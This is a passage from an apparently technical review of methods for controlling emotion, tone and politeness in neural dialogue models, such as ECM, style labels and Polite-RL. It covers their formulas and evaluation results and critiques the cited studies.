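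In another example, a customer complains that the company charged their card before shipping the order. Only the empathetic reply mentions the possibility of canceling it.

The automatic labels can explain this. Keywords such as "sorry" and "inconvenience" appear mostly where something has gone wrong, so the network learned to associate the empathetic setting with talk of faults and repairs.

The offer of help with billing probably has a related cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 replies to a thank-you message contain "glad", "great" or an exclamation mark. That leaves only five from which the network can learn to answer thanks neutrally. Neutral replies to other messages are plentiful, and many of them ask for account details. Because the tone input acts on the decoder in the same way for every message, the network can easily apply patterns learned from the common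 cases to the rare ones. It doesn't always do so. At the neutral setting, the chatbot answered a customer who praised an airline's flight attendants with "Thanks for the shout out", which is fine.

This makes it hard to interpret the finding that passionate replies were more appropriate than empathetic ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that passion suits more requests. Enthusiasm works both for customers who want information and for those who want to vent, while sympathy can seem out of place when someone only wants information. The chatbot's reply of "what happened?" to the question about overseas transaction fees, given at the empathetic setting, seems to be an example.

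But that reply fails because it ignores the question. An agent could write "I know fees can be confusing" and then give the price, and few customers would object. The raters may therefore have marked down the content that came with the empathetic keywords rather than the empathy itself. Sorting the 500 requests into informational and emotional ones would have been a start, and Hu and colleagues recommend a more detailed study of this kind. A better test would have people rewrite the same answer in each tone.

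### Tone and real customers

The raters in this evaluation judged replies to other people's problems. In *Responding effectively to customer feedback on Twitter*, Fuoli, Clarke and colleagues (2020) instead asked British Twitter users to imagine that they had tweeted a complaint about a malfunctioning navigation app they had paid for. Each participant saw one reply from the company, which was either formal or informal and either affective (expressing feeling and concern) or detached. The researchers analyzed answers from 232 people.

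Participants' ratings depended more on whether a reply was affective or detached than on whether it was formal or informal. Among the formal replies, the affective one scored 5.62 for satisfaction and the detached one 3.55, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. Among the informal replies, the scores were 5.67 and 4.59, a gap of about 0.8. Participants also thought the company treated them more fairly when its reply was affective. However, as Fuoli and colleagues point out, both affective replies contained an apology and neither detached reply did. An apology changes the content as well as the tone, since it concedes that something went wrong, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the warm wording alone affected the ratings.

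In real conversations, customers were somewhat less likely to write again after a warmer reply. Singh and Rios (2022), in *Linguistic Elements of Engaging Customer Service Discourse on Social Media*, analyzed about 789,000 Twitter conversations between customers and 108 brands. They trained a model to predict from the opening messages whether the customer would write again after the brand's first reply, and scored the replies with the empathy scheme of Sharma and colleagues. Questions about the problem made a further message more likely (a coefficient of +0.126). Emotional reactions such as "I'm sorry" made it slightly less likely (−0.034), as did a more positive emotional tone (−0.139).

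People generally answer questions, and a customer whose problem is solved has no reason to write back, so Singh and Rios's result doesn't establish that agents should ask more and apologize less. They acknowledge that engagement is only a stand-in for good service and that their data are observational. The chatbot's "what happened?" might count as a success by their measure. Their result also bears on the regression by Hu and colleagues. If an agent's tone affects who writes back, an analysis of only those customers may give a wrong estimate of the tone's effect on customers in general.

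Customers may also want different things from a machine than from a person. One participant in the experiment by Fuoli and colleagues liked the reply because it felt like talking to "a person and not a bot". In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) argue that a cheerful chatbot can cheer customers up through emotional contagion but can also clash with their expectations of a machine. The cheerful agents in their experiments, described in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), used more exclamation marks and words such as "glad", "happy" and "delighted", which is very close to the keyword list for passion. Whether this helped depended on what customers expected of the chatbot.

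The same three researchers have since tested empathy, with worse results. In three experiments, one using a live chatbot that ran on a large language model, the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings after something had gone wrong. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) reports that this often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when someone oversteps a boundary or threatens their control. Customers then considered the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. Small talk may also be unwelcome, since *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports that it backfires when an AI representative chats about something like the flu season before turning to the customer's request.

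Rohden and Espartel (2026), in *Emotional artificial intelligence*, found in three experiments with written scenarios that a more empathetic chatbot raised satisfaction and made participants more willing to recommend the service. On a five-point scale, satisfaction rose from 3.44 to 3.97 for tracking a parcel, from 4.05 to 4.35 for booking a restaurant and from 3.69 to 3.99 for booking a hotel.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In Rohden and Espartel's scenarios, nobody was angry, and the hotel chatbot showed "empathy" by calling the suite a great choice for a wedding anniversary. That is closer to passion under the customer-care study's definitions. Han, Yin and Zhang had their chatbot comment on customers' frustration, as the 2018 chatbot's empathetic setting does with "I understand your frustration". Their experiments are more relevant to complaints, and the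 results are evidence against that setting.

All of these experiments measured what people said they felt. Hu and colleagues had proposed a field study with a brand's own customers. *Persuasive or Neutral* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports one on a travel-planning website, though with a different system. The site's chat assistant used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the researchers set the tone by adding a line to its written instructions. They randomly assigned 282 users to an enthusiastic assistant, a neutral and expressionless one, or one with no instruction about tone.

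Users of the enthusiastic assistant wrote messages that were about 11 words longer on average, but they did not send more messages. In this group, 13 of 86 users (15.1%) bought a subscription, compared with 15 of 105 (14.3%) with the neutral assistant and 5 of 91 (5.5%) in the group without a tone instruction. Clicks on affiliate links did not differ significantly.

The chatbot therefore sold subscriptions no better with an enthusiastic tone than with a neutral one. Jirpongopas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.024 for the difference in subscriptions between the enthusiastic and neutral groups, but this must be an error, because the confidence interval beside it runs from −0.87 to 0.74, which implies a p-value of about 0.87. They conclude that any tone instruction is better than none, because the enthusiastic group bought significantly more subscriptions than the group with no instruction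 (p = 0.042). That result is fragile, since one more subscriber in the group with no instruction would have raised the p-value to about 0.07.

The enthusiastic instruction also told the assistant to play a charming hotel concierge and use emojis, so it changed more than the tone. Jirpongopas and colleagues did not try an empathetic tone. Also, people planning a holiday are in a better mood than people whose flight is late.

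## The Emotional Chatting Machine: a learned vector for each emotion

Zhou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared three models for open-ended chat in Chinese. They tested a plain encoder-decoder model, the same model with a simple emotion input, called Emb, and the Emotional Chatting Machine (ECM), which adds two further mechanisms. Hu and colleagues did not compare their customer-care chatbot with a network that had no tone input, or with one that had a richer one. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user writes "Worst day ever. I arrived late because of the traffic." The plain model answers "You were late." ECM answers "Keep smiling! Things will get better." when set to happy, and "The traffic is too bad!" when set to angry.

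The operator picks one of six categories: angry, disgust, happy, like, sad or other. Zhou and colleagues left the choice to the operator because the right emotion depends on who is replying. For example, a friend may respond to a sad story with sympathy, while an enemy may enjoy it.

The training data consists of 217,905 social-media posts with about 4.4 million replies, or twenty per post. To label the replies, Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on a separate set of some 23,000 sentences that people had sorted by emotion. A classifier based on a list of emotion words was right 43.2% of the time, and the best neural network was right 62.3% of the time. The word list's low accuracy casts doubt on the kind of keyword labelling Hu and colleagues used, though sorting sentences into six emotions is a harder task. If the neural classifier did no better on the chat replies than on its own test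 sentences, more than a third of the training labels are wrong.

### Emb: one vector per emotion

Emb gives each emotion a vector u of 100 numbers. The network learns these vectors during training, as in the speaker model of Li and colleagues. At every word, the decoder updates its hidden state s like this:

sᵢ = GRU(sᵢ₋₁, [cᵢ ; v(yᵢ₋₁) ; u])

The GRU is a recurrent unit similar to the LSTM but with fewer gates. The square brackets mean that three lists of numbers are joined end to end: the attention summary cᵢ of the user's message, the embedding v(yᵢ₋₁) of the previous word, and the emotion vector u.

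Because u stays the same throughout the reply, it shifts the decoder's bias, as the single number does in the customer-care chatbot. However, the shifts for the six emotions need not lie on one line.

Zhou and colleagues expected that a constant push toward an emotion might damage the grammar of the reply, and that the emotion might be hard to notice. By their count, 73.7% of the emotional replies in the training data contain only common words that leave the emotion implicit or ambiguous, so a network that imitates those replies well will often be just as vague.

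### A memory that fades as the reply is written

The first addition, the internal memory, is meant to deal with the constant push. It rests on findings in psychology that emotional responses are short-lived. Each emotion has a learned starting memory m₁ of 256 numbers, and the network uses some of it up with every word:

rᵢ = σ(Wʳ [v(yᵢ₋₁) ; sᵢ₋₁ ; cᵢ])

sᵢ = GRU(sᵢ₋₁, [cᵢ ; v(yᵢ₋₁) ; rᵢ ⊗ mᵢ])

wᵢ = σ(Wʷ sᵢ)

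mᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ ⊗ mᵢ

Here ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Wʳ and Wʷ are learned weights. The read gate rᵢ controls how much of the memory reaches the decoder at this word, and the write gate wᵢ controls how much remains for the next. The full system also keeps the vector u as an input. Because σ gives values between 0 and 1, the memory can only shrink. If a write gate stayed at 0.7, an entry would fall to 3% of its original value after ten words.

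The training loss also penalizes the size of the memory left at the end, which pushes the network to finish expressing the emotion before the reply ends. The loss does not require a gradual decline, though, and emptying the memory after the first word would also satisfy this term. The read gate may matter more than the decay. Because the gate depends on the message and the words so far, the push toward an emotion can vary in strength during the reply, which a fixed shift in the bias does not allow.

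### A gate between emotion words and ordinary words

The second addition, the external memory, is meant to make the emotion noticeable. It splits the vocabulary into emotion words, such as "lovely", and ordinary words, such as "person". The decoder runs a separate softmax over each part, and a gate α divides the probability between them:

αᵢ = σ(a · sᵢ)

P(yᵢ) = αᵢ · Pₑ(yᵢ) for an emotion word, and (1 − αᵢ) · Pₒ(yᵢ) for an ordinary word

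where a is a learned vector and Pₑ and Pₒ are the outputs of the two softmaxes. Suppose the reply so far is "what a" and the gate is at 0.8. If "lovely" has half of the probability among emotion words, its final probability is 0.4. If "person" has 0.3 among ordinary words, it ends up with 0.06.

An operator cannot increase α to get a stronger emotion, because the network computes a new value at each word. In Affect-LM, an earlier model for emotional text, the operator can set the strength directly with β.

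The loss favors emotion words. Wherever the true next word is an emotion word, Zhou and colleagues add −log αᵢ to the loss. But the ordinary cross-entropy loss already contains that term, because the probability of an emotion word is αᵢ times something. The gate therefore pays twice for missing an emotion word and once for missing an ordinary one. If people use an emotion word with probability p at some point in a reply, the loss as printed is lowest not at α = p but at

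α = 2p / (1 + p)

For p = 0.1 this gives 0.18, so where emotion words are rare, the trained system should use them almost twice as often as people do.

### Most of the gain comes from the simple input

Three annotators rated the replies to 200 posts for content and for whether they expressed the requested emotion.

| | Plain model | Emb | ECM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 68.0 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
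| Requested emotion, according to the classifier | 17.9% | 72.4% | 77.3% |
| Content, rated by people (0 to 2) | 1.255 | 1.256 | 1.299 |
| Requested emotion, rated by people (0 to 1) | 0.152 | 0.363 | 0.424 |
| Top marks for both content and emotion | 9.0% | 22.8% | 27.2% |

Annotators rated ECM higher than both other models by a statistically significant margin, and preferred its reply to Emb's in 56.9% of direct comparisons. But Emb alone achieves about nine tenths of ECM's improvement over the plain model according to the classifier, and more than three quarters according to the annotators, without changing the content score. This suggests that a learned vector provides most of the benefit, although Zhou and colleagues present Emb as a baseline that falls short.

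They also removed one part of ECM at a time. The classifier found the requested emotion in 75.3% of replies without the category vector u, 74.9% without the internal memory, and 73.1% without the external memory. The version without the external memory is Emb plus the internal memory, and it beats Emb by only 0.7 points. The external memory therefore seems to contribute more than the internal memory, though the differences are small and reported without error margins. Annotators did not rate these reduced versions, so we don't know which part people noticed.

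The gate also raises perplexity from 61.8, the best figure of all, to 65.9. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the extra term in the loss is responsible. This fits the calculation above, since a gate that overestimates the probability of emotion words predicts real text less well.

Emb's low perplexity is less impressive than it looks because the emotion labels contain information about the words the network has to predict. The classifier computed each label from the reply itself, and that information isn't available when the system answers a new message.

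### 77% according to the classifier, 42% according to people

The classifier found the requested emotion in 77.3% of ECM's replies, and the annotators found it in 42.4%. The annotators' average leaves out the category "other", so the two figures may not cover quite the same replies, but this can't explain the gap. Even if the classifier had counted every "other" reply as correct, the remaining five categories would still average about 73%, assuming equal numbers of requests per category.

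The likeliest explanation is that the same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the generated ones. If it mistakes a phrase for disgust, the network can learn to use that phrase and be scored as correct, even though a human reader sees no disgust. This would also explain how the classifier's labels can match human labels on 62.3% of real sentences but match the requested emotion on 77.3% of generated ones.

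But the annotators' figure may make the system look worse than it is. If most emotional replies by real people are ambiguous, annotators would miss the emotion in many of those too. Zhou and colleagues didn't have the annotators rate any human replies, so we don't know what score a system that replied just as people do would get.

Shen and Feng (2020) found a similar gap in *CDL* when they retrained both models on a related set of 1.1 million Chinese exchanges. Their classifier found the requested emotion in 69.3% of Emb's replies and 75.3% of ECM's, while their annotators gave the two models emotion scores of 0.354 and 0.483. The shares of replies with top marks for both content and emotion were 21.8% and 27.1%, very close to the original results. ECM did less well in *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* (2020), where it fell behind a plain model on automatic measures, although people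 still rated its emotion higher.

Shen and Feng also found that ECM tends to fall back on a stock reply for each emotion. When set to happy, it answers the remark that kind people still exist with "Haha, you too." They argue that fixing the emotion leaves fewer suitable replies, so the network is more likely to produce the most common one. Their system counters this with a second network that tries to reconstruct the user's message from the reply, which is hard to do from "Haha, you too." Training rewards the first network when the reconstruction works. This raised the share of replies with the top score on both measures to 32.5%.

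### Angry replies to happy posts

ECM's success varied greatly by emotion. Annotators found the requested emotion in about 70% of its replies for "happy" and "like", 31% for sadness, 22% for anger and 19% for disgust. When asked for anger, Emb and ECM also gave replies that made less sense than the plain model's, scoring 1.035 and 0.98 for content against its 1.223.

ECM also scored slightly below the plain model for content when set to disgust (1.233 against 1.285). Zhou and colleagues attribute both results to a lack of training data. Anger is the rarest label, with 234,635 replies (5.4% of the total), but disgust has 689,295, more than twice as many as "happy", which got one of the best content scores (1.428). In the data that Shen and Feng used, the labels are more evenly spread and anger makes up 12.5% of replies. The content scores for anger were almost level there, at 1.255 for the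 plain model, 1.220 for the Emb design and 1.240 for ECM, even though that data set has only 138,198 angry replies, far fewer than the original. The number of examples therefore can't be the only cause. A label's share of the data may matter more, or the two groups of annotators may have judged differently.

Another possible cause is that anger and disgust suit few posts. The annotators rated a reply in every emotion to every post, and it is hard to write a sensible angry reply to a harmless remark. In the training data, happy posts mostly received replies labelled "happy" or "like", so the network had few angry replies to happy posts to learn from. For the test post "Knowing the truth, I laughed myself to tears", ECM's replies in disgust ("Is this true?") and anger ("What do you mean? I don't understand.") both express confusion. Zhou and colleagues concede that such pairings fail, and blame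 scarce data, classifier errors or both.

The customer-care chatbot had the same trouble answering a thank-you neutrally. This is awkward for an operator, because a tone input is most useful when the requested tone differs from the one people would normally use.

### 217 styles in a larger model

*Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019), a survey, still described complex emotions as hard for a dialogue system to express, partly because it was unclear how to represent them. In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Facebook represented them with plain words. They started with a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that had already learned to converse from Reddit threads. They then trained it further on conversations with a separator and the name of a style, such as "sympathetic" or "angry", added to the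 end. The encoder therefore reads the style along with the message, whereas in Emb and the customer-care chatbot only the decoder receives it.

The list has 217 styles and covers much more than emotion, from "scholarly" to "rustic". The labels again came from a classifier, which Smith and colleagues trained on conversations about photographs in which crowdworkers had to write in a given style. They then used it to label four collections of ordinary dialogue. The classifier picked the exact style for only 13.0% of test sentences, but random guessing would get 0.5%, and many of the styles are near-synonyms, such as "kind" and "caring".

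One version of the model was trained with a style label on every example, and another with labels on 75% of examples so that it could also reply without one. Smith and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with each version and then guess its style from five options.

| Version | Style guessed correctly | Relevance (1 to 5) | Humanness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always labelled in training, style set | 41.3% | 4.03 | 3.86 |
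| Labelled 75% of the time, style set | 34.9% | 4.23 | 3.77 |
| Labelled 75% of the time, no style set | 18.2% | 4.20 | 4.10 |
| Never labelled | 14.2% | 4.12 | 4.06 |

People recognized the styles well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but less than half the time. Setting a style did not significantly change relevance or how empathetic or engaging people found the model, but it made the 75% version seem less human. ECM's annotators could have recorded that kind of difference only as part of the content score.

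A larger model did not remove the problem with rare tones. Across all styles, the more often a style occurred in the training data, the more often the classifier recognized it in the output (a correlation of 0.66), and negative styles did worst. The crowdworkers' test does not cover this weakness because it used only ten common styles, none of them negative.

The paper's sample replies show this familiar weakness. When set to angry, the model answers a student of English with "That's great! I hate to say it", and goes on to call English one of its worst subjects. The reply contains the word "hate" but doesn't sound angry. Setting a style also changes what the model claims about itself. When set to businesslike, it tells a future surgeon that it studied business administration. Smith and colleagues describe their labels as capturing a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and habits of word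 choice.

They also tested how much information a label gives about the reply it came from. Labels from a classifier given the real reply lowered the perplexity of the 75% version from 10.15 to 9.44. Labels predicted from the previous message alone raised it to 11.14, so a poorly predicted style label was worse than no label.

Further training was much more effective than the plug-and-play approach, which uses a classifier to steer a finished model while it writes. With two categories, very positive and very negative film reviews, the methods were fairly close, at 82.2% and 76.7% accuracy. With 217 styles, the trained model matched the target style in 7.1% of replies and the plug-and-play version in 1.7%. Each plug-and-play reply also took 46 seconds instead of 2.

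*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) tests whether style labels can make a chatbot safer. Replies in a "calm" or "cheerful" style scored better on automatic safety measures, and "hostile" or "cruel" ones scored worse. When people deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot, the calm setting was no safer than no setting, while the hostile one still made it much less safe. As with ECM, the improvement on automatic measures did not appear when people evaluated the system.

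### Asking for an emotion today

Operators today usually request an emotion in the prompt, and the wording of the request matters a good deal. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. Without an instruction, both seldom sounded angry or disgusted, even when the user did. Qwen3-4B replied angrily to 18% of angry messages. The instruction "You are very emotional" mostly made the models sound sad. Qwen3-4B then replied sadly to 95% of sad messages, but only 15% of its sad replies were to sad messages. Zhang and Zhong warn that their scores may be somewhat circular, because a Qwen-family model both labelled the messages and judged the replies.

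Naming the emotion in the prompt works far better. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed LLaMA 3.2-3B to "always reply in" one of six emotions and gave it 480 short accounts of everyday events, a third of which had turned out well. It expressed the requested emotion in 98.96% of its replies. When asked for anger, it succeeded every time, even in response to good news, where ECM had failed. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the emotion.

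Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies, and Wang and colleagues checked its judgments by hand. GPT-4o-mini was not used to train the model it judged, which avoids the circularity in ECM's scores. But it was instructed to consider only tone and attitude, so these figures don't measure whether, for example, an angry reply to a successful product launch made sense.

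## Politeness on a continuous scale: Niu and Bansal's scaled label

In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) let an operator set a politeness score anywhere between 0 (rude) and 1 (polite). With the emotion categories of Zhou and colleagues or the 217 styles of Smith and colleagues, an operator can ask for "happy" or "sympathetic" but not for "slightly happy".

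"Parallel data" would be pairs of replies that differ only in politeness. Nobody had a large set of these for conversation, so Niu and Bansal combined two unrelated collections. They trained their dialogue model on about 245,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts, and a separate politeness classifier on requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

### One label, multiplied by a score

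Before training, the classifier reads every reply in the film data and gives it a score s, the probability that the reply is polite rather than rude. Niu and Bansal then add one entry to the vocabulary, a politeness label. Its embedding u has 300 numbers, which the network learns like those of any word. The program puts this label before the message and multiplies its embedding by the score of the reply, so the encoder reads

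s·u, v(x₁), v(x₂), …, v(xₙ)

where v(x₁) to v(xₙ) are the embeddings of the words in the message.

Suppose the training data contained the complaint "My flight is delayed again!" three times, with different replies, and that u began with the numbers 0.8 and −0.4. (The replies and numbers here are invented.)

| Reply in the training data | Score s | Label as the encoder receives it |
|---|---|---|
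| "Not my problem." | 0.1 | 0.08, −0.04, … |
| "Which flight is it?" | 0.5 | 0.40, −0.20, … |
| "I'm so sorry. Could I rebook you?" | 0.9 | 0.72, −0.36, … |

The message is the same each time, so only the size of the label indicates which reply goes with it. To generate a reply, the operator supplies a message and a score. A score of 0.9 should make apologies and offers more likely, while a score of 0.1 should make brush-offs more likely.

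The idea of multiplying a learned vector by a number came from work on summaries. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (2016), which Niu and Bansal cite as a source of their labelling idea, includes a method that sets the decoder's starting memory according to the desired length. *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length* (2019) gives the method's formula as m = len × b, where b is a learned vector. A program can count the length of a training summary exactly but can only estimate the politeness of a reply.

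### How this differs from a number with three values

A scaled vector is only slightly more expressive than a single number. Like the tone number in the customer-care chatbot, the score shifts the network's bias along one line, but only at the step where the encoder processes the label. Part of the encoder processes the label before the message, so the score, unlike the chatbot's tone number, can also affect how the network encodes the message.

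The more important difference is in the training values. Hu and colleagues trained their chatbot only on −1, 0 and +1, so it had no examples of what to write at 0.5. Niu and Bansal's classifier can give any score between 0 and 1, so if some training replies scored around 0.7, the network has learned from examples what to write at that setting. But they don't report how the scores were distributed, and classifiers of this kind often score most texts close to 0 or 1, which would leave few examples in the middle.

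*LiFi* (2024) extends the method to several attributes at once. Its classifier scores how strongly each training text shows each attribute. After training, the operator sets the desired attribute to a positive number and the others to zero.

### Rudeness as the absence of a signal

When the score is 0, the label's embedding is all zeros, so only the absence of a signal marks the rudest setting. In the customer-care chatbot, by contrast, zero meant neutral.

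In the chatbot, the bias could make up for a shift in the scale because the tone number entered at every step. Here the label enters at only one step, and the same bias is also applied to every word of the message, so it can't simply act as a vector for rudeness. The network can still learn to link a score of 0 with rudeness, since a list of zeros at the start of the input differs from any score above 0, but it has to do so through its other weights. Training changes u in proportion to s, so for the same error, a reply scored 0.9 changes u nine times as much as one scored 0.1, and a reply scored 0 doesn't change it at all.

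If the label's effect fades in a long conversation, the reply may also drift toward rudeness rather than neutrality. Scores from −1 to +1 would have avoided this, but Niu and Bansal didn't test them.

### Errors that come with the score

The classifier was trained on the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a set of more than 10,000 requests introduced in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). Five people rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". The data gives good reason to prefer a classifier to a keyword list. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence had above-average politeness ratings (0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for the scale), but requests with "please" at the start of a sentence, as in "Please do not remove warnings", had below-average ratings (−0.30).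 A keyword rule like the one Hu and colleagues used would treat both the same.

However, the classifier's score is a probability, not an amount of politeness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests as classes, and Niu and Bansal kept these classes. The classifier was trained on no middling requests, so a score of 0.5 means only that a reply is equally likely to belong to either class. The reply may be neutral, or it may mix praise with an insult. People also found middling requests harder to classify. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 37% to 62% of requests in the outer quarters, depending on the website, but for only 3% to 8% in the middle ones.

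The classifier was also not trained on the film dialogue it scored. When trained on Wikipedia requests, it correctly classified 85.0% of other Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of Stack Exchange requests, where guessing would give 50%. Film dialogue is even less like the training data, because every text in the corpus is two sentences long and ends in a question. Niu and Bansal give no accuracy figure for film dialogue, but they print a random sample of scored replies. Most of the scores look reasonable, but "they were in a car accident" got 0.10, and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" got 0.03.

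Random errors in the classifier's labels reduce the differences between settings, but consistent errors change what a setting means. If the classifier regularly labels bad news as rude, the network will learn to talk about accidents when the operator asks for rudeness. The chatbot's "what happened?" came from a similar confusion of subject and tone.

### Fusion: mixing in a polite language model

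Niu and Bansal compared the scaled label with two other ways of using the classifier. The simpler one, Fusion, leaves the dialogue model as it is and trains a second network, a language model, only on film replies with a politeness score above 0.8. At each word of a new reply, the program mixes the probabilities from the two networks:

P(yₜ) = α · P_dialogue(yₜ) + (1 − α) · P_polite(yₜ)

They set α to 0.5. The polite language model receives the reply written so far but never the user's message.

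Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dialogue model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.30 and "thanks" 0.02 as the first word of its answer to the flight complaint. The polite language model gives "sorry" 0.05 and "thanks" 0.40, because polite film characters often say thanks. The mixture gives "sorry" 0.175 and "thanks" 0.21, so a program that picks the most probable word would thank the customer for the complaint. The dialogue model can't rule out a word, because even if it gave "thanks" a probability of zero, the mixture would still give it 0.20.

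An operator could lower α to make replies more polite, but doing so also gives more weight to the network that does not take the message as input.

### Polite-RL: rewarding polite samples

The other method, Polite-RL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a network produces its own attempts and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. For each message X, the dialogue model samples a reply ŷ, and the classifier's score for that reply serves as the reward R. Training then minimizes

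L = L_ML + β · L_RL

L_ML = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

L_RL = −(R − R_b) · Σₜ log P(ŷₜ | ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁, X)

L_ML is the ordinary loss on the true reply y. The baseline R_b is 0.5, so training makes samples that score above 0.5 more likely and those that score below it less likely.

With β at 2, a sample that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, so training pushes the network toward it 0.8 times as strongly as toward the true reply, the film character's actual line. A sample that scores 0.2 gets a weight of −0.6. The largest possible weight is 1, so even a perfectly polite sample can't count for more than the true reply.

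Niu and Bansal wanted a method that didn't require a fixed level of politeness, because some messages are hard to answer very politely without sounding unnatural. The natural answer to "What's your name?" is a name, and more elaborate courtesy would sound absurd. Polite-RL makes each reply more polite only as far as the model's own samples allow. But the finished model has no tone input, so an operator who wanted rude replies would have to train a second model with the sign of the reward reversed.

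### What the raters found

Niu and Bansal drew 300 conversations at random and generated replies with a plain encoder-decoder model and the three methods. They also included two systems that select existing replies. "Retrieval" returns the polite reply from the training data that shares the most distinctive words with the conversation, and "Generic-10" uses the same criterion to choose from ten stock phrases such as "can you clarify?"

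Two crowdworkers saw each conversation with its six replies in random order. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 for politeness and for dialogue quality, which covers relevance and coherence. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was 0.46 for politeness and 0.35 for quality. The last column shows the classifier's average score.

| System | Politeness (1 to 5) | Dialogue quality (1 to 5) | Classifier score (0 to 1) |
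|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Retrieval | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| Generic-10 | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |
| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Scaled label | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Polite-RL | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |

The scaled label and Polite-RL were significantly more polite than the plain model (p < 0.01), and neither differed significantly from it in quality. Fusion lost 0.37 points of quality, and its gain in politeness was not significant. Both retrieval systems were polite but significantly worse in quality than the plain model, the scaled label and Polite-RL.

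The classifier gave Fusion and Polite-RL the same score, but people found Polite-RL's replies noticeably more polite. As with the Emotional Chatting Machine, a classifier used to build a system is unreliable for evaluating it.

Most of the losses in quality come from how the methods work. Half of every word choice in Fusion comes from a network that does not receive the user's message as input. In two of the paper's four examples, Fusion replies "you're a good man", once to a remark about a pretty song and once to a description of a smile. Retrieval matches words rather than meaning, so it often returns a sentence that shares a word with the conversation but is otherwise unrelated.

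With the scaled label, every training example is a real reply to the message before it, and the label only helps the network predict which of the plausible replies follows. Polite-RL is less closely tied to the message because its reward depends only on the reply. But it generates that reply in response to the message, and the ordinary loss still trains it toward the real replies. When asked whether a character is a lying pig, the scaled-label model answers "I don't think so, sir", which is polite and addresses the question.

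Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tested a newer method related to Fusion and found it very fragile. He counted sequences of up to three tokens (words or parts of words) in a text such as *Don Quixote* and turned the counts into probabilities. As a small language model wrote, he added the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplied by a strength λ, to the model's scores for the next token. At λ = 0.1, the output moved toward the style of *Don Quixote*, but at 0.8 it was barely coherent. With news headlines or scientific abstracts, no value of λ helped.

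These results are weak evidence against mixing models, because the formula as printed is flawed. Ahmed changed only the scores of tokens that the style text uses in that context. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the formula lowers those scores and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the style text's tokens less likely. This would explain why the share of word pairs found in *Don Quixote* fell from 48% to 14% as λ rose. Asking the model to write in the style of Cervantes worked much better.

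### Could 300 conversations reveal a small loss?

The scaled label scored 3.39 for quality and the plain model 3.42. Niu and Bansal call these statistically equal, and their abstract says the method works "without sacrificing dialogue quality". However, the test may have missed a real difference, as may also have happened with the passionate replies of the customer-care chatbot.

Niu and Bansal don't report standard errors, but we can estimate them from the other comparisons. The gap of 0.24 in quality between the scaled label and Retrieval was significant at p < 0.01, while the gap of 0.12 between Polite-RL and the plain model was not significant. If the standard error is about the same for all pairs of systems, it is roughly between 0.06 and 0.09. With a standard error of 0.06, the true effect of the scaled label on quality could be anything from a loss of 0.15 points to a gain of 0.09,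 and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 0.17. With a standard error of 0.09, the effect could be anything from a loss of 0.21 points to a gain of 0.15, and the study had the same chance of detecting a loss of about 0.26.

The ratings therefore rule out a loss as large as Fusion's 0.37, but not one about half that size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reaches a similar result by simulating rating studies. It finds that even when ratings vary little, typical designs will probably miss a difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) unless each of 100 texts gets at least ten ratings. That is at least 1,000 ratings per system, and Niu and Bansal had 600. Their study was still larger than most, since *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 generated texts.

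The individual ratings would allow a proper calculation. Niu and Bansal promised in the paper to publish them, but their code page, *polite dialogue generation*, lists only programs and trained models.

Niu and Bansal (2020) provide some further evidence in *AvgOut*, where they used a scaled label to make technical-support replies less dull. Raters found these replies more plausible than a plain model's (3.83 against 3.46) and richer in content (3.47 against 2.62). Niu and Bansal give the same explanation as above, that the label does not pull the model away from real replies.

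But the diversity score's effect in that system is unclear. They generated the replies with a score of 0.015, which by their description should produce very dull ones. Under their formula for scoring a finished reply, a reply of ten different words can't score below 0.9, so 0.015 would also be far outside the range seen in training. Perhaps they rescaled the scores without mentioning it. If they didn't, the network was running at a setting it was never trained on, and the improvement is hard to credit to the requested level of diversity.

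### Three points on the politeness scale

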